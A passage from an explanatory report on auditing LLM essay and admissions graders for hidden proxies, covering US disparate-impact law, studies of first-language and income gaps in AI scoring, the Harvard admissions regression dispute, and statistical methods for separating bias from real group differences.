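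An employer that finds a gap can't simply throw out the scores. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. It is therefore safer to test an AI grader for gaps and correct its rubric before its scores affect any applicant.

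### Practices whose parts cannot be separated

Title VII normally requires applicants to identify the specific practice that causes a disparate impact. But if they can show that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

When a company uses a diploma rule, a typing test and an interview, applicants can compare how many people from each group pass each stage. They can't break down a single overall score this way. Under the exception, the gap in overall scores can satisfy the first step, and the employer then has to justify the score as a whole. Otherwise, an employer might defeat a claim by pointing out that the applicants can't tell whether purpose, clarity or length produced the gap.

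An employer might reply that an LLM judge's criteria can be separated, because experts could rerun the judge on edited answers or ask it for a score on each criterion. But the experts would need the same model and prompt, and the extra scores might not help. Feuer and colleagues found that on Arena-Hard Auto, scores for supposedly distinct criteria were almost perfectly correlated, so they offered little basis for telling the criteria apart.

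The argument may be unnecessary, because a memorandum that accompanied the 1991 law says that closely integrated parts of one test can count as a single practice, such as height and weight requirements that together measure strength. An overall score from one prompt seems at least as integrated as those requirements.

The exception makes it easier to start a case but doesn't decide it. An employer can show that an overall score predicts job performance without knowing what produces the score. A score that partly reflects a hidden proxy could therefore pass the legal test if it predicts well and nobody can propose a better alternative. A criterion named openly in the rubric can still fail, as Duke Power's openly stated diploma rule did. The legal test concerns whether a practice is justified, so its result doesn't show whether the score follows its rubric, which is the question in a search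 for hidden proxies.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

The usual measure of adverse effect is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose a judge shortlists 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 21 of 100 from group B:

Selection rates: 60 ÷ 200 = 30% for A, and 21 ÷ 100 = 21% for B

Impact ratio: 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

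The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. By this guideline, the judge's shortlist has an adverse impact on group B.

But the ratio doesn't depend on the number of applicants. If the judge favoured neither group, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the chance would be less than one in a million. A significance test calculates these probabilities, so it guards against false alarms in small groups. It also catches gaps that the four-fifths guideline misses. If a judge selects 50% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 47% of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8, but chance would almost never produce such a difference. A significance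 test doesn't show whether a three-point gap is large enough to matter.

The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower.

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |

The judge and its scores are the same in every row, yet the result passes the guideline when most applicants succeed and fails badly when few do. A small proxy effect therefore matters most for scarce places such as scholarships. New York City has enforced a rule on automated hiring tools since July 2023. For tools that give scores, the rule avoids the choice of cutoff by comparing the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This makes audits easier to compare, but it can understate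 the disparity if the employer interviews only the top few percent.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, but the federal government has largely turned against enforcing it. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make race-based decisions to avoid lawsuits. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related and hold employers liable only for practices with "no plausible job-relatedness." Applicants would also need strong proof that the specific practice caused the gap, and evidence of an equally effective alternative. An LLM judge that scores job applicants' written answers would probably pass this version of the test even if it gave some weight to a proxy.

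The opinion states the executive branch's view and doesn't bind the courts. In a reply summarized by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of federal employment agencies object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They argue that Supreme Court decisions have long allowed the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact to operate together. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, raises a practical objection in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She warns that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Intent is a poor test for such systems because a hidden proxy can disadvantage a group even if no one chose the proxy.

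The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025–2029 prioritizes disparate treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. The agency also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

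Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal Title VII. The EEOC says Title VII lets it issue binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so its guidance on selection tests never had the force of law. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact because applicants can still sue.

Title VII covers only employment, but most of the AI essay grading described so far takes place in education. Schools and universities that receive federal money fall under Title VI of the same act, which the Supreme Court reads as banning only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies had extended Title VI's ban to disparate impact through regulations, but the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own in December 2025. The Education Department followed in July 2026, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact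 rule* (2026) reports. A college applicant whose essay loses points for a hidden proxy therefore has little federal protection unless someone intended the result. In admissions, the disparate impact doctrine is now more useful for analysis than as a basis for a lawsuit.

California and Illinois have moved the other way in employment. California's regulations on automated decision systems, in effect since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to these systems, require employers to keep related records for four years and make bias testing relevant to a legal defence. An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, whatever the intention. It also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait.

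The best-known lawsuit over AI screening is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley brought in a federal court in California in 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's screening software rejected him. In July 2024 the judge allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed against Workday itself, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, treating Workday's recommendation system as a common policy affecting them all. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they show that a company that supplies an AI grader may be liable for score gaps even if its customers make the hiring decisions.

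### First-language gaps in essay scores

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) measured group gaps in an LLM judge's scores for essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The judge was a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B that Gayed had trained on 480 essays with human scores. It received the full TOEFL rubric and returned one overall score per essay, without reasons. It scored 12,100 essays on new topics, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. Trained human raters had already placed every essay in a low, medium or high band.

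The model chose the same band as the human raters for 77.8% of the essays and was off by two bands only twice. Yet within each band, it scored essays by speakers of European languages higher than essays by speakers of East Asian languages. On the five-point scale, European-language speakers led by 0.33 points among medium-band essays, 0.30 among high-band essays and 0.21 among low-band ones. The ranking of the languages by score was also nearly the same in every band.

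The offsets below are in standard deviations and compare each group with the average essay in the same human band.

| First language | Model's offset within bands | Essays that human raters placed in the high band |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61.2% |
| French | +0.32 | 41.8% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58.4% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 41.6% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 35.8% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28.5% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 31.5% |
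| Chinese | −0.23 | 25.0% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18.1% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17.1% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23.0% |

These offsets could change admissions decisions. Among essays that human raters put in the high band, the model also put 85.6% of those by German speakers there, but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. If a university accepted only applicants whom the model put in the high band, the impact ratio among these writers, all rated high by humans, would be 0.60.

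The number of training essays from each group doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers (56 and 52), but their offsets were −0.34 and +0.11. An earlier study that Gayed cites found that GPT-3.5 also scored German speakers' essays too generously, so the effect is probably not unique to Gemma.

### When a gap reflects a real difference

The TOEFL offsets may still reflect real differences in quality. The high band covers every human score from 4.0 to 5.0. If German speakers' essays in that band were mostly 5s and Japanese speakers' mostly 4s, an unbiased judge would also score the German speakers higher. Gayed acknowledges that the data can't rule this out, because the public collection gives only the bands, not the original scores.

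The table supports this explanation. Across the 11 languages, the model's offset has a correlation of 0.94 with the share of essays that human raters placed in the high band. Quality differences within bands would produce this pattern, since a group with many high essays should also have more essays near the top of each band. A rough calculation, which assumes that each group's quality follows a bell curve with the same spread, puts German speakers' medium-band essays about half a standard deviation above Japanese speakers'. The model's offsets for the two groups differ by 0.89 standard deviations, so real quality could explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. The estimate is uncertain because errors in the human ratings would raise it, while errors in the model's scores would lower it.

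The original human scores would help but wouldn't settle the matter, because the human raters may also have penalized phrasing typical of Japanese speakers more than the rubric warranted. In that case, their scores would make the same bias look like a difference in quality. Jadhav and colleagues' rewritten essays avoid this problem, but they show only that non-native phrasing can lower an LLM judge's score, not how much of the TOEFL gap comes from it.

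Jung and colleagues describe the general problem as telling discrimination apart from differences in group composition. If one group contains more well-qualified people, it will receive more favourable decisions even from a fair judge. Researchers usually compare people with similar qualifications, so the result depends on which factors they control for.

The outcome test avoids that choice by comparing how people do after they are selected. If scholarship winners from one group later do better than the other winners, the judge may have held that group to a higher standard. But Jung and colleagues show that this test can also mislead. In their example, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank lends to everyone whose chance is at least 90%. The approved Black borrowers then repay more often than the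 approved white borrowers, 99% against 95%, which makes it look as if the bank held them to a higher standard even though it used the same one for everyone. The test compares group averages, but a double standard would show up among the borrowers who only just qualified.

Equal scores between groups don't show that a judge is free of proxies either. Suppose one group's essays are better argued, but the judge takes points off for their phrasing. The two effects can cancel out and leave no gap, even though every writer in the group has lost points to a proxy.

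### Gaps that favour poorer applicants

The gaps in an AI judge's decisions sometimes favour the less privileged group. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) tested how four small open models treat socioeconomic status in college admissions. They generated 30,000 artificial applicant profiles, using published statistics to link income with test scores, grades, activities and type of school. In total, the models made 4.8 million decisions on whether to admit an applicant to one of 60 American universities.

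With academic performance and other factors held constant, the models favoured applicants who qualified for a fee waiver, a sign of low income. When the prompt didn't state the university's exact acceptance rate, these applicants' odds of admission were 1.86 to 5.87 times those of other applicants, depending on the model. That would raise a 20% chance of admission to between 32% and 59%. The models also favoured applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college.

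Two less direct signs of wealth had weak effects in the opposite direction. Each step up a five-level scale of ZIP-code income raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8%, and private-school applicants had a slight advantage over those from public schools. Measuring only the overall gap between rich and poor applicants would have hidden both effects, because the larger preference for poorer applicants outweighed them.

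Nghiem and colleagues then asked the models to explain their decisions and used GPT-4o-mini to label the factors in 60,000 explanations. It found first-generation status in 66.8% and fee waivers in 43.9%, but type of school in only 10.6% and ZIP code in 5.1%. The explanations thus often mentioned the signs of hardship that helped poorer applicants, but seldom the factors that helped richer ones. A factor with a small effect would rarely deserve a mention, so these omissions don't prove concealment.

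Whether the preference for poorer applicants is a proxy depends on the university's instructions. Many American universities deliberately consider hardship when they judge an applicant's achievements, but the prompts in this study neither asked for this nor prohibited it. Income is not a protected trait under Title VII, so an income gap matters under that law only if it also produces a gap by race, sex or another protected trait. The Office of Legal Counsel stresses that Title VII protects majority and minority groups alike, so a preference for disadvantaged applicants could also lead to a claim.

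These models are now old and had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. One of them, Llama 3.1, rejected nearly everyone until it had to give reasons. The profiles also contained no essays, so the results, like those of the name swaps, can't rule out a penalty for the kind of writing that often goes with hardship.

### How much an essay reveals about its writer

A judge can use social background as a proxy only if its input contains some sign of that background. Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2020) tested in *AI and Holistic Review* whether application essays contain such signs. They analysed 283,676 essays by 93,136 self-identified Latinx applicants to a selective public university system. They used three statistical models to predict from a single essay whether the writer's household income was above or below the median of about $43,000.

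The models were right 63% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They predicted gender correctly in 70% to 80% of cases, compared with 58% for always guessing the larger group. The simplest model used only word frequencies. A neural network did only slightly better than a standard regression. Because every writer was Latinx, differences between racial groups can't account for the results. Current language models, which can also process an essay's narrative, might infer more.

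The words most indicative of income were more about applicants' lives than their writing ability. Applicants with below-median incomes used "undocumented" 6.5 times as often as the others, and "rent" 5.6 times as often. Higher-income applicants used "scouting" 7 times as often and "Switzerland" 6.9 times as often. Helping to pay the rent can also be evidence of perseverance, like the evening shifts in the earlier scholarship example, so a judge that gives credit for it is not necessarily responding to income.

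The study shows that essays partly reveal the writer's background, so deleting names and addresses doesn't make them anonymous. It doesn't show that any grader uses this information. However, a judge trained on past admissions decisions could learn to reward scouting because earlier readers did, even without receiving information about income.

### Polish after AI writing tools

The essays that Alvero and colleagues studied were written before ChatGPT. If applicants of every background now use AI to improve their prose, polish might reveal less about their backgrounds. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, examined this with 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024, using fee waivers as a sign of low income.

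In 2020, poorer applicants' essays had shorter words and simpler language on average. Much of that difference had disappeared by 2024, and it shrank fastest after ChatGPT's release. But among 2024 applicants whose essays showed traces of AI use, those with fee waivers still wrote essays that were 3.2% shorter and had 4.3% fewer distinct words. Average word length was practically the same in both groups, so a judge that rewards long words would now favour neither, but one that rewards varied vocabulary would still slightly favour richer applicants.

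Signs of AI use in an essay may have become a proxy for the applicant's background. Lee and colleagues estimated how closely each essay's word patterns matched AI-written text, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2024, the average was 0.102 for poorer applicants (those with fee waivers) and 0.080 for the others. The estimates are noisy, since essays written before ChatGPT existed averaged 0.03 to 0.05, and the two groups overlap heavily. Still, 22.7% of the poorer applicants fell in the highest category of estimated use, compared with 18.7% of the others.

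Applicants whose essays had more AI-like text did worse, especially if they were poorer. When the estimate of AI-like text was 0.13 rather than zero, the odds of success were about 22% lower for applicants with fee waivers and 11% lower for others with similar grades, test scores and other credentials. The share of applicants admitted or waitlisted fell from 12.9% to 12.3% among those with fee waivers but rose from 23.6% to 26.3% among the rest, widening the gap from 10.7 to 14.0 percentage points.

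AI writing tools may not have caused the wider gap. The gap had already begun to change in 2022, probably because of pandemic-era policies that made admissions tests optional. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard also changed admissions during the same period. The university made the admissions decisions itself, and Lee and colleagues did not have an LLM judge score the essays. Human readers may have disliked AI-sounding prose, or the applicants who relied on AI most may have had less to say.

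An LLM judge might instead favour AI-sounding prose, since GPT-5.1 favoured answers from OpenAI's models in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, though perhaps partly for their caution. That preference could give poorer applicants a small advantage, while a rubric that tells the judge to penalize such prose could take more points from them than from richer applicants. In either case, AI-sounding prose could act as a proxy for income. This proxy would not have existed in 2020, so an audit based on older essays would miss it.

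## The Harvard admissions case and the dispute over the personal rating

Universities rarely let outsiders see how they score applicants, so researchers seldom have the data to explain a group gap in a real holistic process. But in November 2014 Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a nonprofit organisation that opposes the use of race in admissions, sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian American applicants, and Harvard had to hand over records on more than 150,000 applicants, including the scores its admissions officers had given them. SFFA's economist analysed the records and found a substantial penalty for Asian American applicants, while Harvard's found no significant bias. They disagreed largely about whether a regression should control for one vague score, the personal rating.

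This case involved human readers and a charge of intentional discrimination, but anyone who uses a regression to look for hidden proxies in an LLM judge's overall scores has to make the same choice about what to control for.

### How Harvard rated applicants

Harvard received about 35,000 applications for the class of 2019 and admitted about 2,000. More than 8,000 of the applicants had perfect grades, so grades alone could not decide who got in. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019), an admissions officer read each application and rated the applicant's academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities, usually from 1 (the best) to 4. The officer also rated the letters from teachers and the school counselor, and gave an overall rating based on an impression of the whole file. Committees then discussed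 the strongest applicants and voted. Harvard therefore had separate scores, as in an analytic rubric, but no rule for combining them.

The personal rating was the vaguest of these scores. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) gives the scale officers used.

| Personal rating | Description in the instructions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Outstanding |
| 2 | Very strong |
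| 3 | Generally positive |
| 4 | Bland or somewhat negative or immature |
| 5 | Questionable personal qualities |
| 6 | Worrisome personal qualities |

The scale does not define the qualities it is meant to measure. Harvard's officers testified that they looked for qualities such as integrity, courage, kindness, leadership and grit, but their instructions gave little detail. Harvard rewrote the instructions in the summer of 2018, a few months before the trial. It listed qualities to consider, including maturity, resilience and courage in the face of obstacles, and told officers not to consider race when assigning the personal rating. All the data in the dispute come from earlier years.

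Despite its vagueness, the rating was closely tied to admission. Among the white applicants that Arcidiacono and colleagues studied, 84% of those admitted had a personal rating of 2 or better, compared with 18% of those rejected. Card (2018), in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D*, compared how well each rating predicts admission on its own. The pseudo-R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.20 for the personal rating and 0.09 for the academic rating. A bias in the personal rating could therefore strongly affect who got in.

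### The gap in personal ratings

Asian American applicants had stronger academic and extracurricular ratings than white applicants, but weaker personal ratings. The table shows the share of each group with a rating of 2 or better. It excludes recruited athletes, children of alumni, faculty and staff, and applicants on the dean's special list, many of whom were connected to donors.

| Rating | White | Asian American |
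|---|---|---|
| Academic | 45.3% | 60.2% |
| Extracurricular | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Athletic | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Letter from first teacher | 30.4% | 30.8% |
| Letter from school counselor | 25.3% | 25.1% |
| Personal, from alumni interviewers | 49.9% | 50.3% |
| Personal, from admissions officers | 21.3% | 17.6% |

The last two rows are the most suggestive. Harvard alumni who had interviewed the applicants rated the two groups' personal qualities almost equally, but admissions officers, who had interviewed only a few of the applicants, did not. The officers also had essays and letters, however, so the two sets of ratings were based on different evidence.

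Arcidiacono and colleagues divided the applicants into ten equal groups by test scores and grades. In the top group, 22.2% of Asian American applicants had a personal rating of 2 or better, compared with 29.6% of white, 34.2% of Hispanic and 47.0% of African American applicants. White applicants in the sixth group, just above the middle, did better on this rating than Asian American applicants in the top group.

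The gaps in recommendation letters also widen in the same comparison. Within the top academic group, 44.6% of white applicants had a strong letter from their counselor, compared with 38.3% of Asian American applicants. The figures for the first teacher's letter were 50.2% and 46.6%. Teachers and counselors don't work for Harvard, so at least part of the gap in personal ratings may have begun in the applicants' schools.

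### A model that found a penalty

Harvard admitted 4.9% of the white applicants and 5.1% of the Asian American applicants in this pool. SFFA argued that the Asian American rate should have been much higher, given how strong those applicants were. Peter Arcidiacono, an economist at Duke University, was SFFA's expert at the trial, and Kinsler worked for SFFA as a consultant. Their later paper with Ransom relies on the public records of the case.

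They fitted a logistic regression, in which p is an applicant's probability of admission:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (Asian American) + the effects of all other characteristics

The coefficient b₁ compares an Asian American applicant with a white applicant who has the same recorded characteristics. If b₁ is negative, the Asian American applicant has the lower chance. Its value depends heavily on which other variables the model includes.

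| Controls in the model | Coefficient for Asian American applicants |
|---|---|
| Demographic characteristics | +0.057 |
| The same, plus academic record | −0.434 |
| The same, plus interactions of race with gender and disadvantage | −0.565 |
| The same, plus high school and neighbourhood | −0.378 |
| The same, plus Harvard's ratings, except personal and overall | −0.466 |
| The same, plus the personal rating | −0.330 |

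The coefficients from the third row on apply to men whom Harvard had not marked as disadvantaged. Only the first coefficient is too small to distinguish from zero.

The preferred model, in the fifth row, pools 128,422 applicants from six years and controls for about 350 characteristics. It omits the overall rating because Harvard openly allowed officers to consider race when they assigned it, and both sides' experts agreed on that. It also omits the personal rating because Arcidiacono and colleagues concluded that race had influenced it too.

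Treating an Asian American man who is not disadvantaged as a white applicant would add 0.466 to the left side of the equation, which would raise a 5% chance of admission to 7.7%. The penalty was smaller for women, and a woman's 5% chance would rise to 6.3%. The penalty averaged 1.02 percentage points across all the Asian American applicants in the model. Harvard admitted 5.19% of them, so removing the penalty would have raised their admissions by about 19%.

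Controlling for the personal rating cut the average penalty against Asian American applicants to 0.54 percentage points. That penalty was still statistically significant, and removing it would have raised their admissions by about 10%. Arcidiacono and colleagues conclude that a little less than half of the original penalty worked through the personal rating, and that a penalty remains even if the rating is fair.

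They left out athletes, children of alumni and the other special groups because Harvard treated these applicants differently. Coaches spoke up for athletes, for example, and the dean himself reviewed the files of alumni children. More than 97% of Asian American applicants belonged to none of these groups.

The obvious objection is that Asian American applicants may have been weaker in ways the data don't record. Arcidiacono and colleagues reply that these applicants were stronger on the recorded characteristics that predict admission, and that groups with recorded strengths usually have unrecorded ones too. They also stress that the model fits well, since in their simulations it correctly picks out about 64% of admitted applicants when only about 5% of applicants get in. That is impressive, but the model still misses more than a third of those admitted. A penalty of one percentage point is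 small enough for unrecorded differences to matter, even in a model that predicts most decisions correctly.

### A model that found no significant bias

Harvard's expert, the University of California, Berkeley economist David Card, argued that a model of Harvard's decisions should include everything Harvard considered, even factors an outsider thinks it should have ignored. He therefore kept the personal rating in his model, because it summarised evidence that appeared nowhere else in the data, such as the content of the essays and the full text of the letters.

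Leaving out such evidence can create a false appearance of discrimination. Card gives the example of a firm that pays its staff according to education and years of experience. A regression that controls for education but not experience would make the firm appear to underpay young employees, when they are paid less because they have less experience.

Card also kept athletes, alumni children and other special applicants in the model. They made up only about 5% of applicants but about 30% of those admitted, and he found no evidence that Harvard evaluated them through a separate process. Among them, there was no sign of a penalty for being Asian American. He warned that a researcher who drops the groups without a gap will tend to find one among the remaining applicants, even if the gaps arose by chance. The argument has merit, but the two sides disagree about how much the choice matters. Card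 calculated that adding these applicants to Arcidiacono's model shrinks the penalty by 20%. When Arcidiacono and colleagues added all of them except the athletes, the penalty for other Asian American applicants fell only from about 1.0 to 0.9 points.

Card fitted a separate model for each year and averaged the results, because applicants compete only with others in the same year and the value of a given strength may change. His average was no less precise than the pooled model's estimate, with a standard error of 0.14 points compared with 0.15. He also included the parents' occupations, the applicant's intended career and whether Harvard's staff had interviewed the applicant. His opponent had dropped the occupation and career variables because their categories changed oddly from year to year. In one class, no parent was recorded as self-employed, while in each later class about a thousand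 were. Card explained that Harvard had changed its codes, which is not a problem if each year has its own model.

His average effect of being Asian American was −0.05 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was slightly positive in three of the years and slightly negative in the other three. His standard error implies a 95% interval of about −0.32 to +0.22 points, which rules out an average penalty of a full point across his wider pool but leaves room for a small one. Harvard admitted between 5% and 6% of all Asian American applicants, so a penalty of 0.32 points would still be a relative drop of around 6% in their chance of admission.

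Card also found small, statistically insignificant positive effects for Asian American women and for Asian American applicants from California, who together make up 64% of Asian American applicants. He argued that a biased university would be unlikely to spare so many applicants, and that unrecorded differences were a more likely cause of the mixed pattern. But bias need not be uniform, and a stereotype applied mainly to men would also leave women with little or no penalty.

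The personal rating accounts for roughly half the difference between the two models' penalty estimates. Adding it to the first model reduces the penalty from 1.02 to 0.54 points, and Card's other choices account for the remaining drop to 0.05. This split is approximate because the two models cover different pools and the effect of each change depends on the order of the changes. Arcidiacono and colleagues point out that removing only the personal rating from Card's model makes the penalty significant.

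### Did race influence the personal rating?

Whether to control for the personal rating depends on what caused the racial gap in it. Arcidiacono fitted another model to predict the rating and estimated that the average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a 2 or better, but would have had a 21.6% chance if race had played no part. Harvard offered no competing model in which this gap disappeared.

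He and his colleagues give further reasons to suspect the rating. Asian American applicants were stronger on the recorded characteristics that go with high personal ratings, yet received lower ones. Among applicants with similar grades and test scores, African American applicants had the highest personal ratings, followed by Hispanic, white and Asian American applicants. The groups ranked in the same order on the overall rating, where Harvard allowed officers to consider race. The researchers found no gap between white and Asian American applicants when they fitted a similar model to data from the University of North Carolina, which also rates personal qualities.

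Card replied that Arcidiacono's model of the personal rating lacked the information the rating was based on. Its pseudo-R² was 0.28, half that of Arcidiacono's model of the academic rating (0.56). Adding information about schools and neighbourhoods, along with the ratings from teachers, counselors and interviewers, moved the Asian American coefficient from −0.547 to −0.391. Card expected the essays and letters to shrink it further. Arcidiacono countered that academic controls widen the gap, so the gap with all the controls is about as large as with none. Card considered this irrelevant because most of the missing information is not academic.

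The two also disagreed about whether Asian American applicants were weaker outside academics, and the answer depends on which applicants are included. Card ranked all applicants by their non-academic strengths, using the weights from the admissions model, and found 12.0% of white and 7.8% of Asian American applicants in the top tenth. Arcidiacono and colleagues excluded athletes and other special groups, and found 10.3% of white and 10.4% of Asian American applicants in the top tenth.

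Card's sharpest criticism was that Arcidiacono interpreted similar evidence in opposite ways. The models of the academic and extracurricular ratings also left gaps unexplained, but these favoured Asian American applicants, and Arcidiacono attributed them to real strengths missing from the data. Card asked why missing information could not also explain the gap in the personal rating.

The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the personal rating was unbiased. A reader who thinks of Asian American students as hard-working but bland might overrate them on academics and underrate them on personality, so the same stereotype would produce gaps in both directions. The District Court also considered this possibility, though it had no direct evidence for it.

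To try to settle the matter, Card used Arcidiacono's own models to predict the ratings each applicant would have received if race had no effect, and put these predictions into his admissions model in place of the real ratings. The estimated effect of being Asian American on admission became slightly more negative but remained far from statistically significant. However, he also replaced the academic and extracurricular ratings, in which Asian American applicants had an unexplained advantage. Removing that advantage made them look weaker on paper, and so made a lower admission rate easier to justify. Correcting only the personal rating would have been a more informative test.

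### What the courts decided

Judge Allison Burroughs heard the case without a jury in the autumn of 2018 and ruled for Harvard a year later. She regarded both models as defensible. She used Card's model but, like the opposing expert, allowed for the possibility that the effect of race might differ for disadvantaged applicants. She then looked at the results with and without the personal rating. The estimated effect of being Asian American was negative both times, by well under one percentage point, and was statistically significant only without the personal rating.

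She also found that the gap in personal ratings "has not been fully and satisfactorily explained". She thought unconscious bias might have lowered Asian American applicants' ratings a little, but that most of the gap came from the letters, other influences outside Harvard, or real differences between applicants. In her view, the statistics could perhaps show "what" had happened but not "why", and a claim of intentional discrimination depends on the reason. The admissions officers had all testified that they saw no discrimination, and she believed them.

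That testimony is good evidence about intent but weak evidence about hidden proxies, because people can't report an influence they haven't noticed. An AI judge's written reasons may similarly leave out what affected its score. Judge Burroughs acknowledged the limits of the officers' testimony when she wrote that any bias must have been too subtle for them to see. She advised Harvard to monitor its ratings for racial gaps and to train its officers about implicit bias.

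SFFA appealed. Ten economists filed a brief supporting it, and eighteen professors of economics filed one supporting Harvard. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the ruling. Appeals judges ask whether a trial court's findings of fact were clearly wrong, and don't redo its statistics. They found no such error by Judge Burroughs, including in her use of the personal rating.

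In June 2023 the Supreme Court reversed the result without choosing between the two models. It ruled against Harvard's open consideration of race, a practice nobody denied. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Harvard's goals were too vague for a court to measure, that its use of race harmed some applicants and relied on stereotypes, and that the programme had no end point. His opinion cited a finding that considering race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. That figure compares Harvard's actual policy with one that ignores race, so it includes the effect of preferences for African American and Hispanic applicants and doesn't measure whether Harvard treated Asian American applicants worse than similar white applicants, the question that divided the economists.

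### Omitted-variable and included-variable bias

Card accused his opponent of omitted-variable bias, where leaving a relevant factor out of a regression makes the estimate misleading. Arcidiacono and colleagues accuse Card of the opposite error, included-variable bias, where the regression controls for a factor that is unjustified or a stand-in for group membership. In their view, accepting the personal rating as a control would let any institution hide discrimination, because it could "simply create a rating to penalize the targeted group."

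The legal scholar Ian Ayres has explained included-variable bias with the diploma rule from *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Suppose that 60 of 100 white employees and 20 of 100 Black employees have a high-school diploma, and that the company promotes everyone with a diploma and nobody without one. The promotion rates are then 60% and 20%. A regression that controls for the diploma compares white and Black employees with the same diploma status, who all had the same outcome. It therefore estimates the effect of race as exactly zero, even though the diploma rule caused the gap.

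The diploma is an easy case because it was irrelevant to the job. The personal rating is harder because it probably contained real information about character that Harvard was entitled to use, but may also have contained bias. An analysis of admissions decisions that leaves the rating out loses that information, while one that includes it may hide the bias.

A regression can't separate the two. In an invented example, a judge scores scholarship essays on knowledge and on character, then averages these scores to get an overall score. Groups A and B do equally well on knowledge, but group B's character scores are 0.4 points lower on average, so its overall scores are 0.2 points lower. Many different situations could produce these numbers.

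| Group B's true character compared with A's | Judge's unjustified deduction from B's character scores | Overall gap, not controlling for character score | Overall gap, controlling for character score | True penalty in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 weaker | None | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 weaker | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 stronger | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

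The regressions produce the same two estimates in every row, although the true penalty ranges from 0 to 0.4. Controlling for the character score hides a real penalty in the first row, and leaving it out produces a false one in the second. More essays wouldn't help distinguish the four situations, because the scores would look the same in all of them.

The true penalty need not lie between the two estimates, though Arcidiacono and colleagues assume something similar when they call their result with the personal rating a plausible lower bound. It does lie between them in the third row. In the fourth, the group is stronger than average and the judge's deduction more than cancels its advantage, so the true penalty is larger than both estimates. The true penalty could also be smaller than the estimate with the rating included, if Asian American applicants were weaker on something that neither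 the personal rating nor any other variable recorded. Card's model makes this plausible, since the penalty almost vanished once he added other information and widened the pool.

### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues, who also showed how outcome tests can mislead, propose a method that avoids much of this dilemma. They call it risk-adjusted regression, and it has three steps. A researcher first uses all the available information to predict an outcome that the decision-maker cares about, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The second step compares the groups' chances of a favourable decision, controlling only for this prediction:

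decision = a + b × group + c × predicted outcome

The coefficient b is then the gap between people with the same prospects. In the third step, the researcher calculates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both the decision and the outcome to change the result.

In the diploma example, the first step predicts how well each employee would do the better job. If diplomas are unrelated to performance in that job, having one doesn't raise the prediction. Black and white employees who would do the job equally well then get the same prediction, and the second step reveals the gap that the ordinary regression hid. If people with diplomas do work better, their predictions rise accordingly, and the method treats that part of the gap as justified. A researcher therefore doesn't have to decide in advance whether the diploma belongs in the model, because it affects the result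 only to the extent that it predicts performance.

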